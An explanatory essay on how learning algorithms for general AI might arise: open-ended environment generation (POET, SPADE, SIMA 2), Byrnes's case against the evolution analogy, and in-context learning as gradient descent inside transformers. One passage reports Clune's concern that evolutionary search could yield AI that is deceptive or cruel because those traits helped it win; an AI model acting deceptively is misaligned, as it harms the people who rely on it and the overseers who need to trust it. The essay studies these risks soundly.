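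Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, also wants more research on artificial evolution but is less confident on this point. He warns that in a large simulation with few built-in assumptions, it can be hard to tell whether evolution has begun, and any intelligence that emerges might not be comparable to that of animals or humans. Fewer assumptions also require more computation, much of it used to simulate behaviour of no interest. As a compromise, he suggests that researchers build in the ability to reproduce and let the search modify how mutation, inheritance and selection work.

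### How POET works

Two earlier findings shaped POET. Lehman and Stanley had shown that a search that ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour can solve problems on which a goal-driven search gets stuck. But rewarding novelty alone does not select for performance. Later algorithms therefore kept the best performer of each distinct kind and let a performer from one niche take over another if it did better there, which Clune calls goal switching. These algorithms, like programs that learn by playing against themselves, worked within one fixed environment. Clune points out that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

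POET lets the environments change as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that walks through two-dimensional obstacle courses. A short list of numbers describes each course, setting how hilly the ground is, how wide the gaps are and how tall the tree stumps are. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the robot and earns reward for crossing quickly. By Clune's account, the procedure runs as follows:

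1. POET begins with one easy course and trains an agent on it.
2. When the agent does well enough, POET copies the course and changes the copy slightly, perhaps by widening a gap.
3. POET tries existing agents on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy.
4. A copy of the agent that did best on the new course starts training there, while the original agent carries on with its own course.
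5. POET repeats this with any course whose agent has passed a threshold, so the collection branches out. An agent from one course can also replace the agent on another if it performs better there.

POET never measures general ability. It avoids sparse rewards by keeping each new course within reach of some agent, and it deals with deceptive rewards by moving agents between courses. In many cases, an agent got stuck on its own course, and performance there rose sharply only after an agent trained on another course replaced it.

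POET could still invent only environments that its numerical parameters could describe. It could make a course with taller stumps, but not one with a door, a lake or a chessboard. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original demonstration struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune wanted an encoding that could express any possible learning environment, which he called Darwin Complete. Neural networks could in theory provide one, but he worried that the resulting space might be too large to search.

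He also needed a way to tell useful environments from pointless ones. His most promising idea was to reward an environment if agents trained in other environments master it faster than untrained agents do and still have something to learn from it. The first condition excludes arbitrary puzzles that share nothing with other problems, and the second excludes tasks that are trivial or impossible.

### Environment generators in 2025 and 2026

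Language models can now describe environments by writing them as computer programs. In SPADE, one language model both designs environments and learns in them. Liu and colleagues, who built the system, cite Clune's argument that open-ended improvement needs a vast space of tasks, and note that a Python program can express any environment a computer can simulate. This is close to the encoding Clune asked for.

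As designer, the model reads a document drawn from sources such as web pages, physics forums and textbooks, then writes a small game with its own rules and scoring. It also writes a hint that helps without revealing the answer. As the learning agent, the same model plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer earns a reward based on

regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

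The gap is small if the agent has already mastered the game or if the game is hopeless even with help. It is large for games just beyond the agent's ability. In one game about audio, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65. This gap accounts for 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the agent's win rate is to a target band of 40–60%, so a human choice about difficulty still guides much of the search, as it did in POET.

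Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model and tested each on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and puzzle solving. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Average of eight tests | Mathematical puzzles | 2025 mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 | 61.5 |
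| 400 hand-engineered environments | 53.0 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| SPADE's generated games | 58.3 | 63.3 | 62.8 |

The generated games raised scores more than the hand-engineered ones, but most of the gain came on puzzles that resemble the games, and scores on competition mathematics barely changed. SPADE's lead over the hand-engineered set was 1.6 points for the smallest model, 1.7 for the middle one and 5.3 for the largest. Liu and colleagues describe this as a margin that grows with scale. The evidence for that trend is weak, because the first two margins are nearly equal and part of the jump to 5.3 comes from the hand-engineered set lowering the largest model's competition scores.

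The variety in SPADE's games came almost entirely from the human-written documents it was given. Liu and colleagues measured the diversity of the generated games on a scale where 1 means that every game is distinct. With the documents, SPADE scored 0.68. Without them it scored 0.04, which means that 100 games were about as varied as four distinct ones. A version that kept the documents but did not train the designer scored 0.70, so the training did not add variety, though it helped to set the difficulty. Clune had suggested in 2019 that an environment generator might use the internet in this way. Evolution had no human writing to draw on, so SPADE's success is little evidence of whether an open-ended process can keep inventing by itself.

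Other researchers generate tasks inside three-dimensional worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model trained mostly on recordings of people playing. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. To improve the agent without more recordings, the team had one Gemini model propose tasks that looked achievable from the agent's current situation and another score the attempts. They report that the agent learned new skills this way in unfamiliar environments.

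The team also placed the agent in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an explorable scene from a text description. They cite Clune's proposal and suggest that better world generators and better agents could help improve each other. Their published tests of the agent in unfamiliar Genie worlds were informal and mostly involved finding its way to a landmark. Genie 3 also allowed agents only a limited range of actions and could not reliably simulate several agents at once, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

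Google DeepMind released its successor, Genie 4, to trusted testers in October 2026. The company's blog post, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), lists training environments for robots and agents among Genie 4's uses. A scene now stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before, but The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* points out that this is short for a long training run. It is far too short for an outer loop if each trial has to last years, as Cotra assumed for her genome anchor. Genie also makes whatever world someone requests, so a separate system has to decide which worlds are worth learning in.

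SPADE and SIMA 2 automate only the supply of environments or tasks. In both, people chose the network architecture and the training algorithm, and the agent started as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. In 2019 Clune knew of no attempt to combine all three pillars, and these systems do not combine them either.

### A machine nobody understands

Engineers who assemble a machine piece by piece have some idea of what each piece is for. Clune accepts that an AI-GA is more likely to produce a large black box, but he adds that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter by the time anyone builds general AI. If he is right, both approaches have this problem. Environments written as code might help a little, because researchers can read them. But a single SPADE run uses about 2,400 games under the settings Liu and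 colleagues give, and researchers could know what a game rewards without knowing what the agent learned from it.

Clune was more worried about the AI's values. If researchers copy the violent competition of natural evolution, they might produce AI that is deceptive or cruel because those traits helped it win, and they might not notice that their rewards encouraged this. Competitive pressure could push organisations towards such methods if they seemed faster. He also thought an AI-GA could improve suddenly once someone found the right combination of ingredients, though he considered this unlikely to happen soon. He asked, too, whether it would be ethical to run a process in which simulated creatures might suffer. He concluded that AI-GA research is more dangerous than the manual path, but published anyway because he thought society would pursue the fastest route whatever he did and should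 know the risks beforehand.

### Where the advocates stand now

Clune is now trying to build such a system commercially. *Jeff Clune CV* lists him as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence from January 2026. The company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by GV, one of its lead investors. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company claims that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms.

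The plan starts with a capable learner supplied by people, whereas in 2019 Clune wanted a simple algorithm to bootstrap itself from scratch. GV still cites biological evolution as an inspiration, but it bases its case on the fact that AI is code and can now write code. The system is supposed to find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own program, beginning with automating AI research. It also needs a way to tell useful benchmarks from useless ones, and Clune left the same question open for environments.

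Clune gives his reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, where he treats AI-generating algorithms and self-improving AI as the same thing. He expects enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases, and thinks they outweigh the risks. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. He also thinks open-ended search can make AI safer, citing Rainbow Teaming, a method that generates many different adversarial prompts to find a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them.

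Rainbow Teaming shows that open-ended search is useful for safety testing whether or not it ever produces general AI. The argument from inevitability is weaker. In 2019 Clune wrote that very few scientists were working on AI-GAs and urged the field to invest more. Even if someone would eventually build self-improving AI without him, more money and talent could bring it sooner and leave less time for the safety research he calls essential.

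## The case that people will write the learning algorithm

Unlike Clune, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, doesn't expect automated search to take over the design of learning algorithms. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he accepts that evolution was a search that produced the human brain, but he doubts that developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by running a similar search. He expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves and use automated searches, if at all, to adjust it.

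### The analogy Byrnes rejects

Byrnes defines his target narrowly. The evolution analogy, as he uses the term, has three ingredients:

1. People write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work. It settles what the inner algorithm is and how it operates, and the developers can't explain why the result learns anything.
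3. The inner algorithm is the AGI. Once the search is over it works alone, just as a person can answer a hard question without first producing a few generations of descendants.

He illustrates the second ingredient with an imagined AGI that internally runs reinforcement learning with tree search (looking ahead through branching sequences of possible moves), though its developers don't know it does either.

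Byrnes uses "outer" and "inner" for any pair of nested processes. When gradient descent trains an ordinary network, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the trained network is the inner one. The analogy could therefore hold for ordinary training if the trained network itself turned out to be a powerful learner.

He predicts only that the three ingredients will not occur together. If the second is missing, developers write and understand the algorithm themselves and use a search to choose settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers. He thinks this is quite likely. If the third is missing, the AGI keeps changing its own weights as it works. He thinks this is likely too, because people learn that way, and someone who could not store anything new while thinking about a problem would be like an amnesiac.

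### The genome as source code

Byrnes prefers a different analogy, in which evolution's place goes to the programmers:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | A training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Byrnes thinks the neocortex runs a general learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and chooses actions that should bring reward, while other parts of the brain calculate the reward. A search on the scale of evolution would have to discover both, probably mixed together in one black box. Byrnes thinks engineers are much more likely to work out the learning algorithm separately and write their own reward function. They can ignore much of what the rest of the brain does, such as regulating heart rate or producing an instinctive fear of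 spiders, because an AGI doesn't need it.

One commenter on the essay suggested adding a row that pairs evolution with the software industry, where better code displaces worse code in the market, in academic competition and in researchers' minds. That is a fair description of how machine learning advances, and it makes the research community a kind of outer loop. But it doesn't restore the analogy Byrnes rejects, because the people in this loop can usually explain why they tried each variation.

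### Copying birds without copying evolution

Byrnes expects engineers to approach intelligence the way they approached machines that flap their wings. They studied how birds fly, worked out some aerodynamics, built prototypes and fixed what went wrong, rather than breeding thousands of random body plans and keeping the best fliers. He finds the same pattern in early robots, in what the Wright brothers borrowed from soaring birds, and in research on artificial photosynthesis, where automated search answers only narrow questions such as which molecule to put in a particular spot.

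A commenter replied that machine learning differs from these fields because it already relies on enormous automated searches. Training a network is such a search, the commenter argued, and trained networks had improved greatly with very little change in the training algorithms. Byrnes partly agreed. He wrote that roboticists would probably not think of using an evolutionary search to build a flapping robot, even if it were the best way, whereas machine learning researchers would. But he pointed out that the training algorithms had also changed in important ways, and that people had invented those changes, including the transformer.

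The engineers in these precedents could also measure success easily and often. Someone building a wing learns within minutes whether it produces lift. Tests of general intelligence are slow and ambiguous, which weakens the precedents as support for Byrnes's case. But such tests would also hamper an automated search at least as much as they hamper people, which helps his case.

### Cheap to run and too complicated to write

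Byrnes argues that automated design works so well for image classifiers and so badly for learning algorithms because it suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are far too complicated for people to write.

An image classifier meets both conditions. A computer can run it thousands of times a second, so a search can run millions of tests, and nobody could write down everything the classifier has to capture about the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because it may run for weeks on a supercomputer before anyone knows how good it is, and because in Byrnes's view it rests on a few general principles, such as that things are often made of other things, or that something seen once will probably turn up again.

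The point about compute follows from the arithmetic of nested loops. The point about simplicity is less secure, because an algorithm that is simple to write down may still be very hard to think of. Byrnes accepts that the learning algorithm for AGI depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. He compares the situation to 2015, when nobody could have built GPT-3 because nobody had invented the transformer.

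Byrnes argues that a brain may have had a suitable learning algorithm long before it produced a technological civilisation, because that outcome also depends on the brain's size, its rewards and its surroundings. Evolution's slowness therefore may not mean that the algorithm is hard to find. Early humans had no culture full of ideas to learn from, and they gained little from sharing ideas or listening to them when no one else was doing either. AGI developers can give their systems a library to learn from at the start.

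### What a search can learn from slow trials

The length of each trial also limits how many candidates a search can test. If an outer loop restarts its candidate from scratch every time, as evolution does, each trial must last long enough for the candidate to build up common sense from nothing, which takes children years. Byrnes thinks a barely working AGI would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. He finds it implausible that programmers would wait decades while a search edits the algorithm one step at a time. They would instead do ordinary engineering, looking at each result, guessing what went wrong and running small tests.

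He estimates that such a slow search could gather dozens of bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Keeping the best of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits. Ten years allows 40 rounds of three-month trials, so comparing two candidates per round yields at most 40 bits. Comparing 1,000 candidates per round raises the limit to about 400 bits but takes 500 times the computation. By contrast, the training of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, drew on many gigabytes of information.

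A few hundred bits could still matter. In his replies to commenters, Byrnes guesses that specifying how the regions of the neocortex connect would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, and he accepts that an automated search might supply some of them. His premise that learning algorithms are simple also weakens the argument, because a simple algorithm takes few bits to specify. A search that gains little information might therefore still find a short but important formula, if its search space is small enough and contains one.

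Some searches also get more information from each trial. Gradient descent gave Clune's teacher network a separate correction for each of its parameters every time a student finished learning. Byrnes says he counts outer loops that use gradient descent along with evolutionary ones. The limit of log₂ N does not apply to loops that use gradient descent, although working backwards through months of learning would be far harder than through brief training on handwritten digits.

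Developers could save time by carrying knowledge over from one version of the algorithm to the next. Byrnes thinks this would confirm his view, since people would have to design a separate store for the knowledge, and that design would determine much of how the AGI works. A commenter suggested letting the search copy pieces of a learned brain into its offspring. Byrnes replied that in a black box it would be hard for the search to separate the knowledge from the learner. The search might overwrite knowledge while changing the learner, or preserve a flaw in the learner by treating it as knowledge. He was not sure how serious this problem would be.

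Quintin Pope, another critic of reasoning from evolution to AI, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the best method known for turning a fixed amount of computation into capability is to train one large model rather than millions of much smaller ones with slightly different designs. A developer who uses much of its computation on an outer loop therefore has to train a smaller model. Byrnes has since predicted that researchers will keep using extra computation mainly for larger models and better training.

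But Pope mentions that OpenAI used small models to tune the training process for GPT-4 before the full run. This is an outer loop with short trials, and it works to the extent that results on small models predict what will help a large one. The slow-trial argument therefore applies only to features of a learner that nobody can judge from a small or brief test. The ability to keep building on one's own ideas for months may be such a feature, but Byrnes does not show that it is.

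### The price of a generic network

Byrnes argues that if a search found a suitable learning algorithm inside a large neural network, that algorithm would run more slowly than the same algorithm written by people, possibly by orders of magnitude.

If a language model and an image model have the same design, a computer runs them with almost the same sequence of low-level operations, on different numbers. A program that sorts a list and a program that analyses sound waves use the chip in quite different ways, because people wrote them separately and a compiler (software that translates code into instructions for the chip) fitted each to the hardware. No compiler can detect that a trillion weights amount to a sorting procedure and replace them with an efficient one. If the learner needs to sort or to look things up in a memory, and the developers don't know it, the network has to imitate these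 operations with what its design provides, mostly matrix multiplication. Byrnes imagines a case in which using the chip's real memory would be a billion times faster than the imitation.

This argument is strongest if a general learner needs many different parts, and Byrnes thinks it does. He lists at least half a dozen kinds of learning and processing in the brain, each with its own type of circuit. This is in slight tension with his claim that learning algorithms are simple. He could answer that people can still design an algorithm with half a dozen simple parts, and AlphaStar's hand-written learning algorithm did combine about that many.

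The commenter who objected to the comparison with birds also doubted that the slowdown would be large. Developers can choose a network design that suits the fastest available hardware and let training discover how to use the network's operations. A single fixed circuit can run either of any two algorithms with at most a twofold overhead, since it can contain both and leave one idle. The commenter expected a well-chosen circuit to run nearly any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold slowdown.

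Byrnes answered with the example of the LSTM, an older type of network with a small built-in memory. It could in principle imitate tree search, or store thousands of past games and replay them, but it is poorly suited to either. He anticipated the reply that nobody would use an LSTM now, and said that better designs come from people inventing better learning algorithms. Neither side offered measurements. If the overhead is below tenfold, a developer with no other route to AGI could tolerate it, and the argument would be weak.

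### What searches had found by 2021

Byrnes also argued from history that people had invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of, and that none had come from an automated search over a space of algorithms. This was a reasonable summary of the methods that were famous in 2021, but it was too strong as a claim about all learning algorithms. Decades earlier, simulated evolution had found the delta rule, although people had invented it first.

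The first critic to reply to the essay called it something of a straw man that ignored Clune and a body of work on evolving learning algorithms. As a counterexample, the critic cited a study by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose search had found temporal-difference learning, a standard way of learning to predict future reward. They were searching for a loss function, the formula whose value training tries to reduce. Byrnes calculated that the loss function they found contained at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes. He guessed that to run the complete algorithm, he would first have to write many thousands of lines of ordinary code based on existing knowledge of reinforcement learning. He added that the search could reach temporal-difference learning only because its designers had made sure their language could express it.

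He agreed, however, that an automated search had designed this one important ingredient. The two sides still disagreed about how much of a learning algorithm a search can contribute. Counting bits favours Byrnes, but it treats routine code for storing data as if it mattered as much as the formula that determines what the agent learns. His other test is whether people understand the result. Co-Reyes and colleagues could write down their loss function and explain why it made sense, but nobody can do that for the weights of an image classifier. A learning rule that worked well but that the people who found it couldn't understand would be much stronger evidence against him.

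The critic also accused Byrnes of ignoring Sutton's case for simple methods that exploit computation. Byrnes reads Sutton as warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess. He notes that every success Sutton praises is a learning algorithm that people wrote. Byrnes is right about the examples, but they do not settle whether the same lesson will eventually apply to learning algorithms themselves, as Clune expects.

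Byrnes did not mean to belittle automated search. He told the critic that AGI might be only a few outer-loop searches away, though he doubted it. In later work he counted 385 bits in the result of a search that modified the transformer, and 16 lines of code in the result of AutoML-Zero, the project he knew of that relied most on search. He still expects searches to set parameters such as learning rates and the relative strengths of an AGI's innate drives. He has also said that the evolutionary route would win if people turned out to need hundreds of years to write the code. He thinks researchers in neuroscience and AI may well write it within decades.

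In a later version of his analogy, he imagines evolution as an engineer called Ev. She still corresponds to the AGI's programmers, and a human lifetime corresponds to the AGI's training. Ev gives people a taste for certain foods and an urge to explore, which suit the surroundings she has in mind, but she does not foresee ice cream or video games.

### Whether GPT-3 already counted

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view than any search over loss functions. It could do a task after reading a few examples, with no change to its weights, and nobody had written that ability into its code. Byrnes had said that an AGI should understand a subject better after reading a book about it, and a commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could already do this with a 1,000-word article. An automated search had therefore produced a learning algorithm, unless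 the term meant only an algorithm that people understand. Byrnes added a note to the essay conceding that one can call the trained model a learning algorithm, but he did not think it was the right kind to be an AGI by itself.

The same commenter agreed that several years of weak progress in meta-learning, and evidence that models like GPT-3 learn competently, were reasons to expect a fully automated approach to take longer. But the commenter called this a modest update, meaning that the approach might take about 10^33 operations with foreseeable algorithms instead of 10^28, not that it would never work. The lower figure is 20 times Grok 4's training computation, and the higher one is two million times as much. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach the lower figure in about two years and the higher one in about nine. The higher figure is close to Cotra's median for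 her genome anchor and far below her evolution anchor. A disagreement of five orders of magnitude could therefore determine whether the approach is practical soon, even if everyone accepts that it is possible.

Byrnes set GPT-3 aside mainly because it stores what it learns in training and what it picks up from a prompt in different places. Training changes the weights, while reading a prompt changes only the network's temporary activity. For the trained model to be an AGI by itself, that temporary activity would have to support an ever-growing body of ideas, each built on earlier ones, just as the weights do. Developers would then have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, by two different methods. He also suspected that a model trained to know a great deal has little incentive to learn. He expected developers to let the weights keep changing during use, which would be easier, and he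 thought that if GPT-3's successors did lead to AGI, it would happen that way. He called this the weakest link in his analysis of the different cases.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a long exchange under the essay. He suggested that a system could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, and doubted that people could build so many ideas on top of one another without paper either. Byrnes answered with the example of a bicycle mechanic, who learns thousands of connected facts about how a loose chain looks, feels and behaves. The mechanic's brain stores them so that the relevant ones come to mind at the right moment, but Byrnes thought written notes would become harder to use as they accumulated. Shah suggested that their disagreement depended on whether a reasonably efficient AGI could exist without changing its own weights after training, and he thought it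 could. He expected developers to retrain deployed systems every so often, and said he would be surprised if continuous updating were many orders of magnitude more efficient.

A commenter who had reviewed a draft of the essay agreed with Byrnes that an AGI would need to change its weights during use, but thought the question depended on where the rule for changing them came from. If developers left gradient descent running, the process would look like a human lifetime, as Byrnes says. The commenter was betting that training would instead produce a new update rule, in which case people would not have written the AGI's learning algorithm.

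## The case that ordinary training already produces a learner

Ordinary training may already have done what the commenter was betting on. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent until it predicts text well. The finished model can then pick up new tasks from its input alone, as GPT-3 showed. If this counts as learning, then pretraining, like evolution, is an outer loop that produced a learner, and nobody had to set up a separate search over learning algorithms.

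### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a prompt pairs "t.r!a-i/n" with "train" and "g/a.r-d!e.n" with "garden", then ends with "w!i.n/d-o.w". A good language model continues with "window", although the prompt never states the rule. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model improves at the task using only the material in its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, included removing stray symbols from words among its tests.

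"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the way a language model learns as meta-learning. Pretraining is the outer loop. The inner loop, which the paper calls in-context learning, runs while the model reads a single sequence. Ordinary text often repeats a small task within one passage, such as a list of sums or a list of words with translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few items will predict the rest better, so training rewards it for doing so.

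GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues compared models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones often gained more from the examples.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Its results probably include both. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples. Answers to other trivia questions don't reveal the answer to a new one, so the examples must mostly have shown the model what sort of answer to give. But GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after reading one definition of it, and the word's meaning had to come from the prompt.

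### How attention can carry out gradient descent

The clearest account of what might happen inside the network comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which studies a simple task. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an output y, and the model has to predict the output for a new input, x_q. The outputs follow a linear rule, y = Wx, with a different W in every prompt.

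The textbook way to find W is to start with a guess and reduce the average squared error by gradient descent. With a learning rate η, one step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the new input after one step is

ΔW x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

A transformer's attention layer can compute this sum directly. The layer compares each token's query with every other token's key. The better the match, the more of the other token's value it adds to the first token. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs and the query is the new input, attention adds up each yᵢ weighted by xᵢ · x_q. The result equals the sum exactly only without softmax, which standard transformers use to turn the comparisons into proportions that add up to one.

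Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for the output at x = 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. With η = 0.2, the first layer computes 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3. It also subtracts from each example's output what the new W would predict, and the next layer works on the errors that remain:

| Layer | Outputs still to explain in the two examples | Added to the prediction | Prediction at x = 3 |
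|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer performs one step of gradient descent, which here halves the error. The network changes the data rather than storing and updating W, and the effect on the prediction is the same.

So far this shows only that a transformer's weights can be set by hand to do gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer, again without softmax, on random problems with ten-number inputs and ten examples each, drawing a new W for every problem. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the hand-made ones once the researchers allowed for equivalent ways of writing them. Training also found a good learning rate. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the error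 surface being steeper in some directions than in others.

This is a small-scale example of an outer loop finding a learning algorithm, though people already knew the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

### What large models do

Later papers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even for linear regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) supports gradient descent with steps rescaled to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead use a second-order method, which accounts for how the slope changes and so needs far fewer steps.

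For large language models, the evidence is mostly about behaviour. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT models that read examples in a prompt with models fine-tuned on such examples. The two behaved similarly in several respects on real tasks. However, different algorithms can produce similar behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show which one the model runs.

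GPT-3 can do regression too. According to *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), it predicted about as well as a standard statistical method, Bayesian linear regression with default settings. It also did better on later tasks in a prompt than on earlier ones, apparently because it adjusted its expectations to the kind of problem it was getting. That would make in-context learning an outer loop that improves how the model learns from the rest of the prompt.

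The mechanism in large models remains uncertain. As late as October 2025, *Softmax ≥ Linear* proposed only that transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent", which can also fit curved boundaries. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the learner inside the network can differ from the algorithm that trained it in its learning rate, how it updates and its biases. Byrnes's version of the evolution analogy requires an inner algorithm that its developers don't understand, and in-context learning in large models seems to meet that condition, at least for now.

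### Evolution, a lifetime or something in between

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution," meaning a practical substitute for evolution. A zebra can run within minutes of being born because evolution has built so much into it. Nobody knows how to rerun that process, but developers can give a network a comparable head start by training it to imitate text from the internet, then train it further with reinforcement learning. Karpathy doesn't think the result is much like an animal, and prefers to call it a ghost because it comes from imitating what people wrote.

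Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge rather than knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills the model with facts. Karpathy answered that pretraining gives the model knowledge and, separately, develops the internal circuits that let it learn in context and solve problems. In his view, only the development of these circuits resembles finding a learning algorithm, and the knowledge may hinder it.

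Patel also offered a calculation to explain why models seem more intelligent when they work with material in their context. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so the model's weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per token of training data. When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of activity per token, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. The comparison is useful, but the ratio overstates how much more the model learns from its context. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits. Most of the 320 kilobytes must be derived from what the text and the weights already contain.

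Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, places pretraining between evolution and human learning in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026). He says a model needs trillions of words, far more than any person reads. In his account, people need less because evolution has already wired their brains, while a language model starts from random weights, so its training must also supply what evolution gave people. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

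Amodei's version fits the facts better than comparing pretraining to evolution alone or to a lifetime of learning alone, since pretraining does some of what each does. But his version is hard to test, because almost any result would fit somewhere between the two. He admits that the gap in data is a puzzle and guesses that it won't matter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, is more concerned. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, pretraining has produced a worse learner than evolution did.

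### Learners that are deleted

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with evolution misleads people about how AI will progress. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues against the claim that AI abilities will suddenly increase, as human abilities did, once training produces an inner learner that learns much faster than gradient descent.

Pope compares how much work learning and evolution each do in a generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Then the animal dies, everything it learned disappears, and evolution takes one small step. This loss was unavoidable until human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He thinks this explains the sudden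 rise in human abilities. He argues that AI has no equivalent waste to eliminate, because developers don't run an inner learner for billions of steps and then delete it before taking one outer step.

He adds that in machine learning, elaborate inner loops have rarely justified the extra computation. MAML, which searches for good starting weights, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. A later study removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. The outer loop had evidently found features that already suited the new tasks, which left little to learn. GPT-3's trivia score may likewise mostly reflect what it had already learned in training.

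Pope is right about the scale, but pretraining does contain a small version of the structure he describes. The model starts each sequence with no memory of the previous one, adapts as it reads, and loses that adaptation when the sequence ends. GPT-3's sequences were at most 2,048 tokens long. If we treat each token as one step of inner learning, a human generation is about 600,000 times longer than one of these sequences by Pope's count. With sequences of a million tokens, it would be about 1,200 times longer.

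The more important difference is that evolution loses what an individual has learned when its lifetime ends. Gradient descent can store information from the text in the weights while improving the model's ability to learn from text, so much less is lost when a sequence ends. It also gets feedback from the prediction at every token, rather than only at the end of a lifetime. Pretraining therefore avoids most of the extra computation that nested searches require.

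Once a model is in use, though, Pope's picture starts to apply. A model may spend hours working out how a company's software behaves, then lose what it learned when the context ends unless someone saves it. A way to carry that learning forward would be a little like culture. Its value would depend on how much models discover in use that isn't in their training data. Pope names AIs that seek out new training data as one of two ways progress might still become very fast.

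### Why learn what you already know?

Byrnes's first objection to this route, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, is that training can reward a model for what it already knows rather than for learning. Suppose a model has to read a biology textbook and then answer a quiz. It can succeed by learning from the book or by knowing the biology beforehand. Knowing more at the start makes any task easier, so the reward for learning weakens as the outer loop gets better at supplying knowledge. This problem didn't arise in evolution because a genome has too little room for an animal's knowledge of the world, whereas a language model's weights have plenty of room for knowledge.

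Karpathy has described the kind of failure that Byrnes's argument predicts. When he wrote nanochat, a small and complete imitation of ChatGPT, he used his own code to synchronize eight graphics processors. The coding models he tried in 2025 kept suggesting the standard tool, even though his replacement was in the code they were given. He thinks models rely too much on memorized knowledge, and he wants researchers to find ways to remove knowledge while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core". This is one programmer's experience, and models have since improved.

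The objection is weaker for tasks whose answers nobody could know in advance. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiment, every problem had a new W, so the model could do well only by learning, not by recalling stored answers. Training on ordinary text also rewards learning to some extent, because a model can't reliably predict a character's name in a new story until the story mentions it.

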